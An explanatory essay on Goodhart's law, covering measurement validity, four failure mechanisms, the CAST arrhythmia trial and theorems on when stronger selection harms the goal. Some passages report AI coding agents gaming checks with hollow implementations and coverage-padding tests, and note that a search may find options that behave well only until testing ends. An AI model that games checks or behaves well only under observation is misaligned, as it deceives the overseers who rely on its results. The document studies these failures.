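# When optimising a measure breaks its link to what it measures, and whether replacing the measure helps

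## What does it mean for a measure to track something?

A measure is a number that someone records to learn about something else, or to steer it. Schools record test scores, governments record unemployment and emissions, and companies that train AI systems score the systems' outputs and adjust the systems to raise the score. People usually care about what pupils know, how many people lack work, or whether an answer helped the person who asked, rather than the numbers themselves. A number is useful because it rises and falls with what it measures, but it can stop doing so once people, firms or algorithms work to raise it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and social scientists call it Campbell's law. Some people respond by replacing the number with a better one, and others by repairing its connection to what it measures. We need to know what that connection was to judge either response.

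Suppose a school gives its pupils an arithmetic test. The score is the *measure*, or metric. The pupils' ability to work with numbers is the *referent*, the quantity the school wants the score to track. It is also the *goal*, because the school wants more of it. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the score serves as a *proxy*, a measure that people use in place of a referent that is hard or slow to observe. The *link* is whatever makes the score vary with the referent. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select options, or change their behaviour, to raise the measure. A test that decides a teacher's pay puts far more pressure on the score than a Friday quiz does. *Decoupling* is the weakening or loss of the link under that pressure. *Gaming* is raising the measure by means that do not raise the referent, such as reading out the answers to pupils the day before the test.

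Scores can also be wrong when nobody is gaming them. Classical test theory, the statistics behind educational testing, writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is an error that averages out to zero over repeated tests. In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply this theory to the scoring of machine-written text. They separate random error, such as a particular rater's whims, from systematic error, which shifts scores the same way each time. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from T, or var(T)/var(X), and it indicates how well the score would repeat. High reliability doesn't show that a score measures what it should, since a class that had memorised a leaked exam would also get very repeatable scores.

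### Four kinds of link

A score can correlate with what it is meant to measure for at least four reasons, and the correlation coefficient can be the same in every case. The cases differ in what happens when someone pushes the score up directly.

On a well-run arithmetic test, the skill being measured causes the score. A pupil gets the fraction sums right because she can divide fractions. Teaching her fractions therefore raises her score. A leaked paper or a generous marker would also raise it, but without improving her fractions. Similarly, heating a room raises a thermometer's reading, but so does holding a match to the bulb while the room stays cold. Whether pressure to raise such a score also improves what it measures depends on which way of raising it people find easiest.

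A measure and the thing it tracks may instead share a cause. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), gives the example of thunder and lightning, whose loudness and intensity would correlate more or less perfectly because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. Playing recorded thunder through a loudspeaker would add to the noise without affecting the lightning. Similarly, a head teacher might use a vocabulary test to guess which pupils are good at arithmetic, and the guesses could be decent because good teaching and a quiet place to study help with both. But drilling pupils on the vocabulary list would raise their test scores without improving their arithmetic. Only a change to a shared cause, such as better teaching in every subject, would improve both.

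Sometimes the score records one component of the referent, as a spelling test does. Psychologists call this content validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe as showing that the items are a sample of the universe that interests the tester. Suppose the syllabus has 2,000 words, a pupil can spell 1,000 of them, and the test asks for 20. She should get about 10 right. If she finds out which words are coming and learns the 10 she would have missed, she scores 20 out of 20, as if she knew the whole list, but she can spell only 1,010 words. This studying improved her spelling by about a hundredth of what the score suggests. If it took time away from practising the rest of the list, it may have done net harm.

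Finally, the score may record something that helps to produce what it is meant to track. Schools count attendance because being in class helps pupils learn. Raising attendance can therefore improve learning, provided that the extra attendance resembles the attendance that helped pupils learn before. But Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that pupils who would otherwise have stayed away may sleep through the lesson or disrupt it, in which case the school gains nothing.

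Most real measures combine these types of link. A pupil's exam result is an effect of what they know, the exam samples the syllabus, and revising for it teaches them something. So it makes little sense to sort measures into good and bad ones by type of link. It is more useful to ask, for each way of raising the score, whether it also raises what the score is meant to track.

### Construct validity and the causal account

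Psychologists had to think early about how a test relates to what it measures, because nobody can see intelligence or anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl served on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what evidence test publishers should supply, and their 1955 paper set out the idea of construct validity. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." When testers have a criterion they trust, such as later job performance, they can validate the test just by correlating it with that criterion. Construct validation is for the many cases where no criterion or body of content seems adequate.

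The method amounts to testing a theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results favour the anxiety interpretation. On this view, the meaning of "anxiety" comes from the web of laws that connect it to other things, which they called a nomological network. Validity is a matter of degree, and one can sometimes put bounds on it. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) reflects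 something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a task that does call for creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36 per cent reflects creativity, which puts the true share between 36 and 84 per cent.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replaced all this with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Borsboom argues that psychology has no laws precise enough for a network of them to single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many things qualify. Borsboom also argues that correlation is the wrong relation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but weighing people does not measure their height. A metre stick does measure the length of rods that are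 all equally long, even though there is no correlation between length and reading in that batch. The practical advice that follows is to study how the attribute affects the score, for instance how a pupil gets from understanding fractions to a correct answer.

Some researchers still follow the older usage. Xiao and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validation applies to the inference people draw from a score. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "construct validity" to mean whether the treatment and outcome in an experiment on AI models reflect what the research question was about.

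The causal account seems the more helpful of the two for measures under pressure, because it directs attention to the path between referent and score, which is where gaming enters. But its standard is low. If half the pupils in a class have seen the test in advance, knowledge still causes some of the variation in scores, so the test meets both conditions while being nearly useless for ranking anyone. The account also requires the referent to cause the score, whereas someone designing an incentive needs raising the score to advance the goal. Manheim cites the 2004 definition while warning against rewarding metrics that correlate with the goal but do not cause it, which is a separate requirement. A thermometer meets the definition, but paying people to raise its reading is a poor way to warm a house. Paying for attendance might improve learning, even though attendance does not measure learning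 in Borsboom's sense.

### Why ordinary behaviour is a poor guide

Evidence that a measure is valid reflects how people behaved when the evidence was collected. Suppose a pupil's score is S = R + bG, where R is what she knows, G is the hours she spends on tricks that help only with the test, and b is what an hour of tricks adds to the score. In a year when the result has no consequences, G is close to zero for everybody. Scores then follow knowledge almost perfectly, but the data contain no information about b, because G did not vary. Even a huge sample and a correlation of 0.99 between scores and knowledge would fit b = 0 and b = 10 equally well. If teachers' pay is then tied to the score, G starts to vary, and how well the score tracks knowledge depends on b, which cannot be estimated from the earlier data.

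Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that a regularity in economic statistics can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

A target therefore needs *validity under optimisation*, meaning that the measure has to track what it is meant to measure among the options that optimising it would produce. The only direct way to check this is to produce some of those options and see whether it does. Cronbach and Meehl described a version of this check in 1955. They listed experiments in which testers tell people to answer truthfully, or to make themselves look good to an employer, and see how far the scores move. On coaching, they followed an earlier psychologist, Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises scores and also improves a pupil's intellectual functioning at school, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning;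 if it raises scores without improving schoolwork, the test has poor validity. This is the right experiment, but it covers only the coaching that the experimenter thought of, and people whose pay depends on the score will think of other kinds.

Running a full benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, is expensive, so researchers use a small subset of the questions to estimate a model's full score. König and colleagues report that this proxy fails for the best-performing models, so a developer who used it to look for the best model could miss it.

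### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Three people get credit for the general warning, but they said different things. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, was probably first, with versions from 1969 on. His best-known version, from a mid-1970s paper that appeared in print in 1979, says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 about money-supply targets that had stopped behaving as expected. According to a 1984 reprint of *Problems of Monetary Management*, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in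 British universities, gave the version people now usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was reworking a sentence that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

Campbell's claim is about degree, and it covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. Teaching gets worse, and the scores become uninformative. Goodhart's claim is about prediction, and describes a relationship between two quantities that fails whether or not anyone cheats. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also compares it there with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past relationships mislead because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat more general, because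 the authorities also want to show that they have hit their targets and may overlook manipulation to do so.

Strathern's sentence lacks Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". Read literally, it would be refuted by a single measure that stayed good after becoming a target, while Campbell's and Goodhart's wordings would not. None of the three explains how the failure happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) has since distinguished four mechanisms.

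### Selecting and intervening

"Optimising a measure" can mean selecting among existing options without changing them, or intervening to change the options or how people behave.

Selection can work with any of the four links, including a shared cause, as long as the correlation holds among the candidates at hand. Height is correlated with skill at basketball, so a coach who knows nothing else about the candidates does better choosing by height than at random. But Manheim points out that among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. Manheim also notes that colleges that admit students based on high-school grades may favour those who took easier classes, even if no student changes anything in response.

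Intervention requires more of the link between a measure and the thing it tracks, because changing the measure must also change that thing. Thicker soles increase a player's measured height but don't make the player better at basketball. Manheim also describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. Students then ask questions to get marks, which disrupts the lesson. If the teacher had instead used the count to choose students for an advanced class, without announcing it, the choice might have been quite a good one.

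Evidence that a feature predicts a high score is easily mistaken for evidence that the feature causes it. Newer AI models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but their newer architectures may not explain all of the improvement. König and colleagues warn that training data changed over the same years, as developers increasingly tuned the mix towards benchmark tasks. Choosing a recent model may be sound advice for someone who wants a high score per unit of computing, but adopting only its architecture might achieve much less than the trend suggests.

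In practice, selecting people by a measure also gives them a reason to change their scores. A college that admits on grades is only selecting, but next year's applicants know the rule, and some will pick easier classes because of it. Large-scale selection can also cause trouble without any such reaction, because a search through millions of candidates for the highest score may turn up strange ones of a kind that no validation sample contained.

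## How does optimising a measure break its link to what it tracked?

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone. A causal failure requires an intervention, and an adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. The mechanisms also differ a good deal in how much damage they do.

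### Noise, and the best of 1,000

Regressional failure comes from noise. Whoever selects for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, including luck.

Suppose a company wants the ablest of 1,000 applicants but can see only their test scores. Write the score as M = G + N, where G is ability, N is luck on the day, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution: (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the expected top score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because ability and luck have the same variance, each accounts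 on average for half of a given score, and the winner's expected ability is about 2.3. If the company could see ability directly, the expected ability of the applicant it chose would be about 3.2.

The same calculation works for other numbers of applicants:

| Applicants | Expected top score | Expected ability of the top scorer | Expected ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
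| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A company that takes the 4.6 at face value overestimates ability by 2.3 points. But it still does far better than by hiring at random, which would give an average ability of 0, and a larger pool improves the result further. So this mechanism alone makes people overestimate what they get, without making the result worse. Wentworth, in *Constructing Goodhart*, starts from the same observation that if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, more optimisation still helps on average under a wide variety of assumptions. An exception can arise when the errors have heavier tails than the goal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites work showing that the relative thickness of the tails matters.

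With many applicants, the top scorer will usually not be the ablest. Score and ability correlate at 0.71 in this example, so with two applicants the higher scorer is the abler one three times in four. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which, with about 190 applicants, the correlation had to be about 0.92 for a 50 per cent chance that the top scorer was also the ablest. Such a mismatch is weak evidence against a measure, because with enough applicants it becomes likely at any correlation below 1.

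*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, recommends correcting for the disappointment with a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score towards what is typical. Here that means halving every score. The company would then correctly expect 2.3 from its winner, but it would still hire the same person because halving the scores doesn't change the ranking.

The correction changes the choice only when the noise has some structure to exploit. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, each candidate's score is their ability plus or minus exactly 10, with even odds. A score of 11 almost certainly means an ability of 1, so the noise can be removed. With two candidates, this doubles the expected ability of the person chosen, from 0.28 to 0.56. With 1,000, it raises expected ability only from 3.04 to 3.24, because ranking by raw score already picks the best of the 500 or so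 who got the extra 10 points.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. That seems right, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed when policymakers relied on it, whereas here the company can calculate the shortfall in advance.

### Leaving the familiar range

Extremal failure happens when options with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary options on which people observed the link. A basketball coach who chooses the tallest of 20 candidates will probably do quite well. But a coach who searched the whole human population for height would have found Robert Wadlow, or someone like him. Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

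Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, the model was only ever approximately right. Suppose a school finds that pupils who do one hour of homework a night learn 9 units more than those who do none, and pupils who do two hours learn 16 more. A straight line of about 8 units an hour fits this fairly well. If the true relationship is 10h − h², where h is hours of homework, the gain peaks at 25 units with five hours and falls back to zero at ten, where the straight line predicts 80. The effect of the squared term was small over the range the school had observed.

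The other way is a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who had correctly learned how gauge readings relate to storm damage in ordinary weather would then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional failure shows up even with mild selection, so people can measure it early. Extremal failure may give no sign until the search is strong enough to reach cases where the measure stops tracking its target, so a successful pilot is less reassuring than it looks.

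*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four mechanisms to AI agents that write software. Its example of extremal failure is a set of 2,243 recorded runs in which the agent produced a hollow implementation that satisfied the automatic check. It also describes agents that, when told to maximise test coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests execute), write tests that run the lines without checking the logic. These cases fit the definition of extremal failure because few programmers working normally would write such code. They could also count as causal failure, because the agent raises the score without improving the program's quality.

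### The drugs that worked on the measure

In causal failure, someone sees that a proxy and a goal are correlated and raises the proxy, but this does not bring about the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and doctors can count them with a portable recorder. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, cite a fourfold higher death rate among patients with more than ten such beats an hour. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* reports a lower figure, 2.6 times the risk of dying within a year. The early beats were associated with other risk factors, such as a weakly pumping heart, but still predicted death after adjustment for them. Doctors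 often prescribed drugs that could control about 90 per cent of these arrhythmias.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out whether suppressing early heartbeats saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had six or more early beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial's design, patients first took the drugs openly. Only those whose early beats fell by at least 80 per cent, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 per cent, went on to the main trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting a drug and who was getting a placebo. So a drug had already improved the measure in every patient in the comparison. Of the 2,309 patients recruited, 1,727 passed the open stage, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989).

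After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but they stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths.

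Part of the explanation is that irregular beats and death share a cause. *The influence of location and extent of myocardial infarction* found that the extent of the damage to the heart strongly determined both, and suppressing the beats does not repair that damage. If nothing else had been involved, the drugs would have made no difference to deaths, but they more than doubled the number. They must therefore also have done some harm that the count of early beats did not measure, and nobody knew what it was when the final results came out.

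Patients whose early beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, but they were already at lower risk. A doctor who compared the two groups would have wrongly concluded that suppression worked, so ordinary clinical experience would not have exposed the problem. Random assignment was needed to separate the measure's predictive value from the effect of changing it.

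The *Preliminary report* left open whether the result applied to other kinds of patient, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later stretched it to heart conditions the trial had not studied.

CAST is a case of mistaken causal beliefs, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure can happen without any. Someone may correctly understand how wind speed relates to a windmill's output, and still build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, disagrees and treats every case as a mistake about the causal relationships. On that view, the builder's model was wrong because it left out the windmills' effect on the wind. The dispute is mostly about words, though Mateusz's version is useful in practice because it prompts us to ask what the person intervening failed to know.

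### Wentworth's nail factory

Wentworth uses an old story about Soviet nail factories to show how to tell when optimising a proxy will do harm. In the story, planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

Wentworth's simplified causal graph of a nail factory has arrows running from the factory's decisions to the economic value of its output. Every decision affects value through the number of nails, their size or their strength, and the planners reward the number. This is harmless for some decisions. Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so ranking options for machines by nail count gives the right order. Ranking mould shapes by nail count can give the wrong order, because a smaller mould yields more nails but also smaller ones, and the count leaves out the value lost through the smaller size.

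The general rule is that a proxy is safe if every causal path from the decisions to the goal runs through it. If some paths bypass it, optimising the proxy can sacrifice whatever lies on them. In CAST, the drugs evidently affected survival by a path that did not run through the early beats. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* gives another example, in which an agent told to make a program fast produces code that is fast but unmaintainable. The paper files this under regressional failure, but the problem is that maintainability lies on a path the speed measure misses, which has little to do with noise.

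A path that bypasses the proxy makes harm possible but not certain. If the factory starts with a mould that produces giant, useless nails, switching to a smaller one improves both the number of nails and their size. Wentworth argues that real organisations seldom start there, because people adopt changes that improve one thing without worsening another as soon as they notice them. Once those changes have been made, the organisation is in a position economists call Pareto-optimal, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. From there, the factory can only make more nails by making their size or strength worse.

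The discussion under Wentworth's essay includes a small model of this. Let x be the quantity of nails a factory makes and y their quality. The value is x + y, and the factory can reach any point where x² + y² ≤ 2. The best point is x = y = 1, with a value of 2. Suppose the factory favours quality over quantity and starts at x = 0.2 and y = 1.4, on the edge of what it can do, with a value of 1.6. Rewarding quantity alone first moves it along the edge towards the best point, and the value rises to 2. If the reward continues to push it along the edge, the factory ends at x = 1.41 and y = 0, with a value of 1.41, below the initial 1.6.

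Points scattered evenly over the inside of that circle give a correlation of 0.71 between quantity and value, the same as between score and ability in the hiring example. Selecting harder always helped in the hiring example, but here it helps for a while and then does damage. Someone who knew only the correlation could not tell the two cases apart.

The argument's weak point is its premise about where organisations start, which Wentworth supports with reasoning but no data. Many workplaces probably have slack that nobody has tried to remove. If so, the model predicts that a crude target can do real good there, at least until the slack runs out.

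### When someone else responds

Adversarial failure involves another party whose goals differ from those of the measure's user. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where that party acts on its own initiative from cases where the user has given it an incentive.

Even without being offered an incentive, another party can exploit a selection it knows is coming. Suppose a hospital buys equipment by a rating that reflects quality and, to some extent, how polished the brochure is. A supplier that knows this can fill its catalogue with products that have both a high profit margin and a glossy brochure. When the hospital selects for high ratings, it favours polished brochures, which now come with high profit margins. The supplier has not changed the rating formula or falsified anything. Margin and rating need not be related across all the products it could have offered, and the relation appears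 only among those it chose for the catalogue.

The standard example of an incentive breaking the link is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras in the end than before. Nobody had a reason to breed cobras before the reward, so the problem would not have shown up in earlier experience. Economists have modelled in detail how strongly people shift their effort in this way, which depends on what they are paid for and what they have to give up.

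*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be much use. The objection has some merit, since the supplier works through noise and the cobra breeders work through a causal route that bypasses the goal. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the failure, while the other labels describe how it happened. The category still matters, because an adversary looks for weaknesses on purpose and will tend to find them sooner than they would turn up by accident.

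The adversary can be one of the options being searched rather than a person. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some options that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there. Such options are hard to catch by testing, because an adversarial strategy is more likely to succeed if it involves behaving well until the test is over.

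### How the mechanisms combine

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example have seen the test beforehand, which adds 6 points to their scores, and that they are on average as able as the rest. The best of the 990 honest applicants still scores about 4.6, but the best of the ten cheats scores about 8.2, so the company almost always hires a cheat. It is in effect choosing the best of ten applicants instead of the best of 1,000, so the expected ability of its new employee falls from 2.3 to about 1.1.

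Several mechanisms operate at once. The cheating is adversarial, and it raises scores without raising ability. The top-ranked applicants are now a different population from those in the middle, as in extremal failure, and luck still helps decide which cheat wins. Yet the correlation between score and ability across all 1,000 applicants has fallen only from 0.71 to 0.65. Halving the scores no longer gives an accurate forecast of ability, since it would predict 4.1 for the winner. *Embedded Agency* warns that this Bayesian remedy is only as good as its assumptions. A trial run in which the company chose from ten random applicants would have included no cheats about nine times in ten.

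*Embedded Agency* suggests that as optimisation gets stronger, the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This seems right about the start of the list but less so after that, because later mechanisms can also appear under weak optimisation. Even a mild attempt to bring rain by carrying an umbrella fails, and the drugs in CAST did harm at ordinary doses. Still, someone who has dealt with the noise in a measure has no grounds for thinking that the other problems are gone.

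### What a better instrument would cure

A more accurate measure reduces regressional failure. If the company gives each applicant four independent tests and averages the results, the variance of the luck falls from 1 to 0.25, and the expected ability of the top scorer rises from 2.3 to 2.9, out of a possible 3.2.

Whether a better measure fixes extremal failure depends on where the link breaks. A sturdier wind gauge fixes the hurricane problem because the fault was in the gauge, but measuring Wadlow's height more accurately would not have shown whether he could play basketball. Manheim suggests replacing height with a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience, which measures more of what matters instead of measuring height more precisely. He expects this to be only a partial solution without a clear causal model of what makes a good player.

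More accurate measurement can help when someone tampers with the reading, for example by altering exam marks after the test. It would not have fixed the cobra bounty, because the cobras were really dead, and an inspector who counted them perfectly would still have paid the breeders in full.

More accurate measurement helps least with causal failure. CAST's investigators could already see that the drugs suppressed early heartbeats, and a perfect recorder would have shown the same thing in finer detail. They discovered the harm by counting deaths in two randomly assigned groups, which took about 1,450 patients and most of a year.

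## When does harder optimisation harm the goal, and when does it only stop helping?

In the hiring example, a larger pool of applicants always raised the expected ability of the person hired. In the nail factory model, rewarding quantity raised the value of the output at first, then pushed it below where it had started. Several researchers have proved theorems about when to expect each result. Some theorems concern how a measure's errors are distributed, and others concern measures that leave out something people care about.

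Optimising too hard can leave someone worse off than if they had stopped earlier, or worse off than if they had never started. The second harm is much more serious, but some of the best-known theorems establish only the first.

### Light and heavy tails

The score is again M = G + N, where G is the goal and N is the error, which may now have any distribution. The effect of harder optimisation depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition: N is heavy-tailed if Pr(N > x), the probability of an error above x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × Pr(N > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Otherwise, N is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while power laws, where Pr(N > x) falls roughly as 1/x^k for some fixed k, are heavy-tailed.

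A standard normal error exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws and 6 about once in a billion. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has power-law tails. When it is rescaled to have the same variance, an error drawn from it exceeds 3 about once in 145 draws and 6 about once in 1,050. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 therefore makes exceeding it over a million times rarer for the normal error, but only about seven times rarer for the t-distributed one.

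Kwa and colleagues prove that selection can become useless under three conditions:

- G and N are independent, and G has a finite average.
- N is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If N₁ and N₂ are two independent errors, Pr(N₁ + N₂ > x) / Pr(N > x) must approach 2 as x grows. This means that a huge total almost always comes from one huge error and not from two fairly large ones.
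- G has a sufficiently lighter tail than N. For some p > 1, t^p × Pr(G > t) / Pr(N > t) must approach 0 as t grows.

Then, as t rises, the expected value of G among candidates with M ≥ t approaches the average of G among all candidates, so someone who demands ever higher scores ends up with average candidates. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the expected result is no worse than choosing at random. Independence guarantees this because, at any given level of luck, a minimum score can exclude only the less able candidates.

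A companion theorem covers errors, such as normal ones, whose tails fall faster than exponentially, so that Pr(N > t + 1) / Pr(N > t) approaches 0 as t grows. If G is independent of such an error and has a finite average but no upper limit, G's expected value rises without limit as the required score rises.

For example, suppose half of a company's applicants have ability 0 and half have ability 2, so the average is 1. Luck is independent of ability, has variance 1, and follows a normal distribution, the rescaled t distribution, or a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exactly exponentially. Score and ability correlate at 0.71 in all three cases, as in the earlier hiring example. The table gives the expected ability of the applicants who pass.

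| Score required | Normal luck | Laplace luck | Heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Above 2 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Above 3 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| Above 5 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Above 10 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| Above 20 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.16 |
| Above 100 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.03 |

With heavy-tailed luck, requiring a score above 2 admits about a quarter of the applicants, nearly all of them able. Requiring a score above 10 admits one in 3,200, and about a third of those have ability 0. To score above 20, an applicant with ability 2 needs luck above 18, and one with ability 0 needs luck above 20. Luck above 18 is only 1.4 times as likely as luck above 20 under the heavy-tailed distribution, so a score above 20 is very weak evidence of ability. Under the normal distribution, luck above 18 is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely as luck above 20.

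In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the same three patterns hold for any goal with an upper and a lower limit, provided the error is independent of the goal. They study best-of-N selection, in which an AI model writes N answers to a question and the user gets the one a second model scores highest. As N grows, the expected quality of that answer approaches the best possible if the errors are normally distributed, levels off above the average if they follow a Laplace distribution, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

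### No, benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume for most of their results that the goal and the error are independent. They study how the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring candidates changes as selection gets stricter. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, so among the top candidates, those with higher scores tend to be worse. If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal does, the correlation approaches 1, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extremely good candidate.

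By the paper's rule of thumb, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. That limit is about the top half for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for ρ = 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule can be much too cautious. In the table above, the correlation is 0.71, so the rule would mean not selecting at all. Yet choosing the top quarter nearly doubles expected ability, even with heavy-tailed luck. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule would mean stopping at the top 1 in 256, but harm begins only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

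A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and defined four possible outcomes of ever stricter selection:

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal among top scorers | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Rises to its maximum |
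| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In the original hiring example, where ability and luck are both normally distributed, stricter selection still finds abler people, even though score and ability become almost uncorrelated among the very best scorers. So a weak correlation among top scorers is poor evidence that optimisation has gone too far.

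The two papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it to mean a negative correlation among the top scorers. The heavy-tailed column of the table is strong in that sense but only weak by the 2025 definition, because expected ability returns to its average of 1 rather than falling to its minimum of 0.

### Errors that depend on the goal

If goal and error are jointly normal, a measure that correlates positively with the goal at the start never turns harmful, however strict the selection, even if goal and error are correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When the required score m is high, the expected goal is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which Majka and El-Mhamdi prove for a > b. Its sign depends only on a + c, the covariance between score and goal.

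Other kinds of dependence can do much more damage, even when the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, ability is standard normal. People with ability between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else gets an exact score. If everybody had that error, expected ability would rise without limit as the required score rose. Making the scores of the best people exact ought to help, but it does the opposite. Scores above 5 come almost 20,000 times as often from the middle group as from people whose ability really is above 5. Expected ability therefore stops rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it appears to be 1, the top of the middle group.)

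Selecting the highest-scoring options does worse than choosing at random if the scores of bad options have the most variable errors. Gui and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on quality. If the spread is greatest at one quality level, the quality of the selected options approaches that level as selection gets stricter. If that level is the lowest, selection favours the worst options. In one of their simulations where this happened, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so testing how well they ordered typical answers would not have revealed the problem.

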